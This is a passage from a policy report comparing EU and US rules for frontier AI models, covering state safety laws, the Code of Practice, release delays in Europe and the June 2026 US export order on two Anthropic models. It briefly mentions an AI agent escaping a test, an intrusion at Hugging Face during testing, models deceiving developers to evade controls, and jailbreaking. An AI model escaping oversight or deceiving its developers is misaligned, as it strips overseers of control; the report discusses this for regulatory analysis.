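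A fine is far from certain, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption might cover them. The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 obliges developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use, and that the word would have little purpose if nothing before release counted. A court may have to decide, and until it does, it is uncertain whether Europe's binding rules apply to the kind of accident that frontier developers have actually had.

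### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's wording more closely. Illinois legislators had only passed SB 315 when Gundani-Charumbira described it, but Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The New York law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect in January 2027, so only California's law is in force in December 2026.

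Law firms disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes what is essentially a national framework. The second description seems closer for frontier developers. Illinois closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so a company can probably write one safety plan and publish it for all three states.

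Under the Illinois text, such a plan must explain how a large developer decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does in that case, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The developer must review the plan every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The plan must also cover models used only internally, and the developer must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of those internal risks, normally every three months.

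From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. New York's legislators originally included an audit too, but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

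Illinois can penalize a company up to $1 million for breaking its own plan, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation, but no one in the state government has to approve the plan first. A developer that covered all the required topics but set itself lax limits would seem to comply, and the auditor would check whether it had kept to those limits.

### Comparing the duties

| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
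|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ operations, or by designation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any maker of a covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 |
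| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial tests | Developer's own assessment, with a public summary | Developer's own assessment, with a public summary | Developer's own assessment, with a public summary |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators test most new models, under the Code | None | None | Yearly audit from 2028 |
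| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

The safety plans resemble each other because officials in Brussels and legislators in US states both turned parts of the companies' own practice into rules. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks saying how they would measure severe risks and when they would hold a model back. Several had already written one, and the rules came later. Both sides seem to have borrowed mainly from the companies, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting the resemblance to transatlantic cooperation.

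The plans have different readers, though. American developers have to publish their plans, and the state relies on journalists, researchers and employees to notice when they fall short. California and Illinois both protect employees who report violations. In the EU, the detailed documents go to the AI Office in confidence, and the Code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to reduce a risk. Regulators can therefore learn much more about a model under the European system, although the public may learn more under California's.

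The outside checks also differ in what they cover. An auditor in Illinois will examine whether a company followed its procedures, while an evaluator under the Code examines what the model can do. A company could therefore pass the Illinois audit with a dangerous model, or fail over missing paperwork even if its model is harmless.

The two systems might treat the break-in at Hugging Face differently. Illinois defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has come about, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. The one other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent's escape from a test might fit that category,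 depending on how it got out. A developer might not have to tell Illinois about an intrusion that hurt nobody, but the intrusion would be a good candidate for the Code's five-day report on cybersecurity breaches.

However, the state laws are clearer than the AI Act about internal use. A developer in California already has to plan for the possibility that a model escapes its oversight before release. Whether developers in Europe have the same duty depends on how judges interpret the exemption for research.

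### Could either side accept the other's rules?

Illinois lets a developer satisfy SB 315 by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state finds that document's incident reporting and audit requirements at least substantially equivalent to its own. California has a similar provision for incident reports. Neither state extends this to EU rules, so a company that follows the Code of Practice still has to comply separately in Illinois. Legislators could include foreign rules with a short amendment, but the Code's five-day and fifteen-day reporting deadlines would be an obstacle because Illinois allows only 72 hours.

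Article 55 of the EU's AI Act lets developers show compliance through "alternative adequate means". A developer could offer its published American plan as evidence, and the Commission would judge whether it was enough. The Commission would be assessing one company's practices rather than American law, so it wouldn't need an agreement with Washington. It could still ask for more, which makes this a weaker arrangement than the one the SEC adopted for accounting standards in 2007.

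### Washington's orders and bills

The US still has no federal law on the safety of frontier models. President Trump has instead tried to limit state laws. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and agencies to withhold some funding from states that kept them. The aim was pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, but a president can't achieve that by order alone. It requires an act of Congress or an agency acting with authority from Congress. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Illinois passed its law seven months after Trump's order, despite the threat to funding.

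In June 2026 Trump signed a second order, which invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release and ruled out any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* treats the arrangement as licensing in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework works.

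This complicates the usual contrast between binding European rules and voluntary American ones. The Commission has many published powers but has not yet used them to take a model off the market, while the US government has already done so without a frontier safety law. A company that disagrees with the AI Office knows which duty is at issue, can see the case file and can go to the EU's courts. A company negotiating access in Washington has much less to rely on, and if a future administration lost interest in the framework, developers would have no obligation under it to keep taking part.

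Members of Congress have proposed very different replacements. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, which is stricter than anything in the EU's AI Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, as Reason described in November.

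A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and Politico published in October, is at the other end. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. None of these proposals has become law, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses when a new Congress with new majorities begins.

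The federal outcome matters more to the comparison with Europe than any further state law would. A statute like Hawley and Blumenthal's would give the AI Office an American counterpart with similar powers. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could remove the American duties most like the EU's, including Illinois's audit requirement, and widen the gap.

### Who is divided this time

In 2003 European governments disagreed about the invasion of Iraq, and EU law could not make them agree. Some American politicians also opposed it, and 133 members of the House and 23 senators voted against authorising the war in October 2002. But once Congress had authorised it, the president decided what the country would do, and allies knew which position they were accepting or rejecting.

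On frontier AI the positions are nearly reversed. European governments argued hard over the AI Act's model rules, and France and Germany tried to weaken them before the Act passed. They partly succeeded, and the same law now binds all twenty-seven member states. The 174 abstentions on the Omnibus are a sign that plenty of disagreement remains, but governments and parties now argue within the EU's institutions, and developers face a single supervisor.

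The United States has no single position. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. The president has threatened to sue states like Illinois. The White House disavows licensing, but the Commerce Department has forced a company to withdraw its models. Members of Congress from both parties want rules, and their bills range from a ban to a system weaker than California's.

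No American regulator can settle rules for frontier models on behalf of the whole country, which undermines the Iraq comparison because it assumes two sides that can fall out and make up. The European Commission can find state officials who agree with it in California, New York and Illinois, much as Rumsfeld could find friendly governments in a divided Europe, but those officials can't commit the United States to anything. By contrast, when the SEC accepted international accounting standards in 2007, its commissioners decided for every American stock exchange in a single vote.

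## Whether developers build one model for both markets

A company that sells under two sets of rules can make a version for each market, as the truck maker did when it spent $42 million on one for Europe. It can also build everything to the stricter standard, or stay out of the stricter market for a while. Frontier AI developers have mostly released the same model in both markets, but they have released some products built on those models weeks or months later in Europe.

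### The Brussels effect and a forecast for AI

A Brussels effect occurs when companies adopt a stricter European standard everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term in 2012 and gave five conditions for it. The EU needs a market too big for companies to give up, regulators who can enforce the rules, and rules stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also cover something that can't move away to avoid them. A bank can shift its money to another country, but European consumers stay in Europe. Finally, law, technology or cost must prevent companies from separating their European business from the rest, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

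Frontier AI meets most of the other conditions. American chatbots receive more than 95 per cent of Europe's chatbot traffic, according to *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026). Their makers would therefore lose a lot by leaving, even if they have invested less there than the manufacturers who stayed out of the Iraq dispute. The AI Act applies to any developer whose models reach users in the EU, wherever its offices are. Enforcement is the weak point because the AI Office has few safety staff.

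Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought parts of the EU's AI rules were likely to have both a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, and a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. They expected European rules to have more influence than American or Chinese ones. They thought the de facto effect was most likely for large American companies whose systems the Act classes as high-risk.

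The forecast relied on a draft that had no special duties for makers of general-purpose models. The EU added those duties later, and companies now have to follow them. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, so the part of the forecast rated most likely hasn't been tested yet.

### Which duties affect the model itself

A trained model is a file of weights, and a developer can use the same file to serve customers in Europe and the United States. If it tests the weights for dangerous abilities in order to sell in Europe, the results also hold for America, so skipping the tests there would save nothing. If it retrains the model to remove a dangerous ability, Americans get the safer model too. Securing the weights only in Europe would not protect them, because a thief could steal the same file from a data centre in Texas.

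Rules about training are the most expensive kind to follow in only one region. If EU copyright law made a developer leave out some of its training data, the developer would have to train a second model to use that data elsewhere. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $78 million, and newer models cost far more.

Other duties don't tie the two markets together like this. The Code of Practice requires developers to send reports to the AI Office, and writing them doesn't change the product or give American regulators any information. A developer can also switch off a feature for users with European accounts. Some safeguards can differ between markets too, because developers often run them as filters around the model. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 described them as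 the same underlying model with different safeguards for different customers. A company that can do this could also use different safeguards in Europe and the United States.

A company therefore usually has little reason to meet the European duties that matter most for catastrophic risk only in Europe. The main exception is safeguards that annoy users, which a developer might drop wherever the law allowed. A developer could also avoid the EU duties by never releasing a model in the EU.

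### Who signed the Code of Practice

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, which still included the big American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral AI, had also signed, but no major Chinese developer was on the list.

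Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. In July 2025 it called the Code's copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it went well beyond the Act.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies signing the EU code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that companies could resist the pressure, although Meta still had to comply with the AI Act.

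Meta, the company most hostile to the Code, released its Muse Spark model in the EU and the United States at the same time. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the Act requires, gives 8 April 2026 as the date the model entered the EU market, and Fortune (2026) reported the American launch on the same day. Other developers have been slower to publish their summaries. When enforcement began in August, researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as still missing, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. They also found the published ones very hard to locate.

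### Do the companies' safety plans apply worldwide?

The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force in 2025 tied precautions to what a model could do, and none set a lower standard for a particular country. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. It applied them to the model as a whole because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

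One would expect this pattern if testing and security are hard to confine to one region. But Anthropic took that step more than two months before the EU's duties applied, and the companies had promised such frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of American state bills, the AI Act and the companies' own frameworks, describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". So a worldwide safety plan is poor evidence that EU law caused it.

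The law may matter more for keeping the plans in place. OpenAI's voluntary framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A developer that relied on such a clause in Europe would still have to convince the AI Office that the remaining risk was acceptable. It could relax its filters for Americans only, but it would have little reason to cut back the testing.

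### What reached Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the best count of late releases. It was published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation that also published Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast. The paper covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7 per cent. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26 per cent for the EU.

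That gives 68 cases across the two markets. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each, and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation. They attributed nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of their data and were not yet enforceable. Britain is a useful comparison because it kept much the same data protection law after leaving the EU but has no AI Act. The researchers attribute Britain's lower rate to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slowness to clarify how the law applies to language models.

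Their figures also show that little of the difference concerned the model itself. For 71 days in 2024, Europeans could not use Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus through its web app, while it was the highest-ranked model in the world. Developers in Europe could build applications on it from the first day, so the model was evidently available there and the delay was in the consumer product.

Several other products arrived late or not at all around the same time:

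- Google launched AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in the US in May 2024 and was soon extending them to more than 100 countries, but not to Europe, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Several EU countries got them in March 2025.
- In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next Llama model, which could process images, video and audio, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", The Decoder reported. Meta published the weights in September but wrote into the licence that EU residents and EU-based companies had no right to use the versions that handled images.
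- OpenAI released Sora, which makes video from text, in December 2024. It was still unavailable in the EU and Britain when Fortune (2025) complained about it in January, and arrived at the end of February.

In November 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed a different law for each company: the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, for Apple; the AI Act for OpenAI; and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, for Meta. None of the AI Act's obligations applied before February 2025, so a company that cited it in 2024 was either concerned about future obligations or making an excuse.

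CEPA reported that many European policymakers suspected companies were holding products back to make a political point. The evidence doesn't fit that suspicion very well. If the delays were a protest against the AI Act, they should have increased as its enforcement approached. GovAI's researchers found that they generally became rarer, and that the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the first five months of 2026. The companies did give some specialised models only to selected organisations, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) describes one result.

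In autumn 2026, products that act on a user's behalf were still arriving late in Europe. OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September. Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain could not use them, though Business Premium customers everywhere could, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026). OpenAI lifted the exclusion on 2 December, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that a limited start made sense because the agents needed so much computing power. That explains why OpenAI began with a small group, but not why it left out European Pro subscribers. The AI Act can't fully explain it either, since it doesn't apply in Britain or Switzerland. Data protection is a likelier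 reason, because both countries have laws similar to the EU's, but OpenAI may simply have treated the region as one market.

Meta's Muse agent took even longer to reach the EU. It opened to Americans on 8 September, according to StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026), and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the EU three months later, on 7 December. Meta had released the Muse Spark model in both places on the same day in April. An agent handles a lot of personal data, and offering it in only one region costs very little.

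These delays might shrink without any change to the AI Act. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) noted in July that the European Parliament was considering a separate proposal to make the data rules easier to apply to AI. She also warned that a review of copyright law could have the opposite effect.

### One company's fine against its costs

The maximum fine for Microsoft is easy to calculate from its published accounts, although the company signed the Code and so is not an obvious candidate for a fine. The AI Act's 3 per cent cap applies to worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. Nagrath gives Microsoft's revenue for the year that ended in June 2025 as $281.7 billion, which gives a maximum of about $8.45 billion. The Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026, so a fine today would be based on the year that ended in June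 2026, and the maximum would be higher if revenue grew.

Nagrath objects that the fine is based on the whole company's turnover rather than its AI revenue. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year in early 2025, and on those figures the maximum fine would be 65 per cent of that amount. Nagrath writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. The article also mentions a maximum of 7 per cent, but that higher rate is for banned uses of AI, such as social scoring, and doesn't apply to the duties of model makers.

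Estimates of what compliance costs a frontier developer are hard to find. Song (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, gives about €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. That figure appears to come from a 2021 study that the European Commission paid for and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, carried out with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The Commission was proposing the Act at the time, so it had an interest in a low figure, while opponents used the same study to argue that the Act would cost billions. The think tank's researchers replied that the critics had wrongly assumed that companies did none of what the Act required already.

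The study's estimate is for a modest system, such as software that sorts job applications, so suppose that complying for a frontier model costs a thousand times as much, or €29.3 million a year. Microsoft's maximum fine is roughly €7 billion. On cost alone, Microsoft should comply if it thinks that not complying carries more than about a 1 in 240 chance of the maximum fine each year. Regulators rarely fine companies the maximum. The largest GDPR fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was a little over a quarter of the most the law allowed. If a fine under the AI Act were a quarter of the maximum, the break-even chance would be about 1 in 60.

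Few companies would accept those odds if they thought the AI Office was paying attention. But even a small risk of a fine would justify complying, because frontier developers already did much of the testing before the law required it, which makes the extra cost smaller than the total. The fine probably changes their behaviour most on duties they would otherwise neglect, such as publishing summaries of their training data.

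### Was the Brussels effect ever real?

At the June 2026 conference that Gundani-Charumbira summarises, Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, said the Brussels effect had always been more hope than reality and jokingly called it "Brussels fan fiction". He thought the GDPR, with its heavy compliance costs, was a warning to other countries rather than a model. Joseph Dunne, who was milder, recalled that the EU had intended the AI Act to repeat the effect but doubted that it would.

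Jungherr's claim is too strong when applied to the GDPR. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that companies offering language models still use the GDPR's terminology in their privacy policies, nearly a decade after the EU adopted it. Companies can copy the wording without handling Americans' data as the GDPR requires, but its spread shows that the law has some influence abroad.

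The same study supports Dunne on the AI Act. It found only faint traces of the Act in the companies' privacy documents, and only Mistral, a French company, referred to it explicitly. But privacy policies are an odd place to look for references to a law about model safety. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched a better place, the pages where developers document their models on Hugging Face. It found a little over 1,500 records mentioning the Act, a tiny number for a site with millions of public models and datasets. Most developers there are far too small to have frontier duties, so this is better evidence about the Act's general reach than about the leading companies.

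Even if a developer builds one model for both markets, that model may not follow European law in either. Aithos, a non-profit, tested 12 leading models in ten scenarios drawn from the GDPR and the AI Act, including manipulation and the misuse of personal data. According to *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* (Mitchell, 2026), all of them failed core checks, and some broke the law in up to 93 per cent of the scenarios. The law binds companies rather than models, so a court would also consider how a company had deployed the model and what other controls it had. Even so, the result suggests that developers have not redesigned their models' behaviour around European rules.

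Few other governments have copied the Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, is the clearest case, with extra duties for uses it classes as high-impact. In the United States, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not mention Europe when he called for outside evaluators and other measures, though much of what he proposed had been European law since August 2025. Amodei may have reached the same ideas independently, or he may have thought that crediting Brussels would hurt the proposal in Washington. An American politician who wanted to copy the AI Act would have the same reason not to mention it, so the de jure effect is hard to measure in the country that matters most.

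Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction that European rules would have more influence than American ones looks weakest. After US export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, GovAI researchers concluded that American national security concerns may now limit Europeans' access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

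## Export controls, trade threats and the link between security and AI rules

In 2003 the United States went to war in Iraq despite French and German objections, but it kept trading with both countries almost as before. The Pentagon kept its French caterer, and Washington did not try to change French policy by withholding American software. Governments in 2026 have been much more willing to use trade and technology in disputes. Trump has threatened European countries with tariffs over territory and over fines on American companies, and in June his administration cut all foreigners off from two American AI models. Washington doesn't seem to have aimed that order at Europe, but for eighteen days it decided which models Europeans could use.

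### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's two most capable models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had the same underlying abilities. Fable had more safeguards and was for general use. Mythos was so good at finding flaws in computer code that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, these included health, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries, which used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

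On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, in the United States or abroad. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered a Belgian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. It probably had no quick way of telling which users were American. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

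The government was concerned about jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic said the letter contained no details, and that officials had described only a narrow trick that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

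A user's nationality is a poor guide to whether the user is dangerous. If the trick unlocked Fable's hacking skills, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. The government responded to doubts about the model's safeguards with export controls that barred foreigners, perhaps because it had few other tools. Congress has not given any agency clear authority to take an unsafe model off the market, but the Commerce Department can restrict exports with a letter.

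### The G7 talks and the restoration

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met three days later at Evian in France. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries talked to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models despite the ban. According to a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, which cited unnamed diplomats, the partners could be countries or companies. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

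In the last full week of June, the government granted the first exemption, which let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 companies and federal agencies based in the United States (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos or Fable, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day.

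In return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they could look for weaknesses, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). None of this gave European governments a role in deciding which models their citizens could use.

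### What the cutoff showed about Europe's dependence

The cutoff did little practical damage. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* noted, and so did competitors' models. Allies worried that the same thing could easily happen with more models and for longer. Zach Meyers, research director of the Brussels think tank CERRE, told the Associated Press (*AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026) that Europe, Canada and others could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI".

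Two months earlier, Calcara and Meyers (2026) had anticipated this problem in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*. They described American export controls as serving three competing aims: denying technology to adversaries, helping American industry and winning concessions in trade deals. Allies could not predict which aim would prevail, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration had consulted them much.

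The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 put countries into tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had sided with Washington over Iraq, faced stricter limits than France and Germany, which had not. The tiers were supposed to reflect how well each country could prevent chip smuggling, not how loyal it was, but the rule shows that loyalty didn't secure looser limits. Trump's administration rescinded the rule in May 2025 because it thought the rule hurt American companies.

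The June order ended quickly, perhaps partly because it also hurt Americans. Anthropic had to switch off Fable for customers in Ohio as well as Portugal, so American companies had reason to complain. They might have less reason next time, because a developer that expects more such orders could learn to check where its customers come from, and a ban could then apply only to foreigners. The exemption for American organisations in late June was a step in that direction.

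American export rules have divided a software market before. In the 1990s Washington restricted the export of strong encryption, so Netscape offered Americans a browser with strong encryption and most foreigners a much weaker version. The government largely dropped those limits in 2000, after American companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors not bound by them. European users of frontier models have fewer non-American suppliers to turn to than encryption buyers had then.

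### The Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982

European governments had defied an American order of this kind before. In the early 1980s several of them agreed to buy Siberian gas, and their companies had contracts to supply equipment for the pipeline. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan stopped American companies from supplying the project. On 18 June 1982, less than two weeks after a G7 summit at Versailles failed to settle the matter, he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies making equipment under American licences. This covered John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy, which were building turbines around parts designed by General Electric.

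Margaret Thatcher's government, Reagan's closest ally, resisted as firmly as anyone and ordered British companies to honour their contracts. The French government ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to ship its compressors. Washington retaliated by restricting those firms' access to American goods and technology, but the equipment still went to the Soviet Union.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with Moscow, but France promptly denied being part of any such agreement. American manufacturers had lost orders because of the sanctions, which had failed to stop the pipeline, and Washington had trouble defending them while it was selling grain to the Soviet Union. Gas began to flow in 1984. The alliance recovered well enough for Britain, West Germany and Italy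 to start accepting new American nuclear missiles a year after the dispute ended.

The 1982 dispute is in some ways a closer precedent for frontier AI than Iraq, since it also involved export controls that reached companies in allied countries. It suggests that such controls don't last when they hurt American business and fail to achieve their purpose. But the Europeans could defy Reagan because the factories, workers and finished compressors were in Europe. No European government could have requisitioned Fable 5 or ordered it back on, because Anthropic controlled the weights and the service.

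Europe also defied the United States over Iran in 2018, with much less success. Trump had left the international agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and restored sanctions that threatened any foreign company doing business in Iran. The EU, which still supported the agreement, forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions. Most large companies left Iran anyway, because they valued the American market and American banks far more than Iranian customers. France, Germany and Britain set up a company, INSTEX, to handle trade with Iran without American banks. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

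### Coercion through dependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained cases like the Iranian one in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that countries often depend on each other unequally, whereas economists had often expected trade to discourage quarrels because each side had something to lose. In networks such as international payments and internet traffic, newcomers connect to whichever hub already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the business.

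A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect". To do either, it needs suitable laws and agencies, so a large economy alone is not enough. The United States had these in finance. When it restored sanctions on Iran, the bank messaging service SWIFT disconnected some Iranian banks, although it is a Belgian company and European governments opposed the sanctions.

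Frontier AI fits the theory fairly well, though it isn't really a network. Customers can switch from one developer to another much more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT. But the main alternatives to Anthropic are also American, and the government had asked OpenAI for restrictions too. For Europeans, the hub is effectively the United States rather than any one company.

Anthropic's new promise after the June episode also means American officials will see its models before anyone in Europe does. The company keeps data from Fable's customers for 30 days, which it says is necessary to detect jailbreaks. American agencies' access to such data has already brought down two transatlantic agreements, so this large new store of prompts could become part of that dispute.

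A common reply is that coercion works only a few times, because the dependent side learns to reduce its dependence. Farrell and Newman partly expected this, writing that governments that fear being targeted may try to isolate themselves from the network or reshape it. Calcara and Meyers give examples. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, Japanese exporters lost business and companies diversified. American controls pushed China to develop its own advanced chips faster, and in 2025 Beijing told its large technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips.

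The two arguments are compatible because they apply over different periods. Coercion works at first because a country can't replace a frontier developer in eighteen days, but if it works often enough, the country has a reason to spend ten years building a replacement. China had the money, the engineers and a government able to give orders to its companies. Europe has some of the money and engineers, but it has been slow to act on its calls for technological independence.

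### Europe's turn to its own suppliers

The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, so the order can't have caused it. The package includes plans to boost European AI, and the Associated Press linked it to distrust of the American companies that dominate the industry. The order did help the Commission's case. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) described the order as confirming European fears of an American "kill switch".

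The package distinguishes four levels of provider. This is more flexible than a ban on American suppliers, since a public body could require a high level for medical records and accept a low one for booking meeting rooms. How much business it would move to European companies depends on which contracts require the upper levels. Any part that needs new legislation also needs approval from the European Parliament and the national governments, some of which will not want to pay more for a weaker product or to provoke Washington.

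Some governments have already started replacing American software. France is making its civil servants switch from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video system. In AI, though, "sovereign" often just means "not American". Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for its own language model, now belongs to the Canadian company Cohere.

A European frontier model would also need American chips. Calcara and Meyers note that Trump said in November 2025 that he would reserve Nvidia's most advanced chips for American companies, though his chip policy has changed several times. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the leading producer of the machines that make advanced chips. That leverage would be awkward to use, because Washington has so far been the one pressing the Dutch to restrict ASML's sales to China, and EU governments disagree about China.

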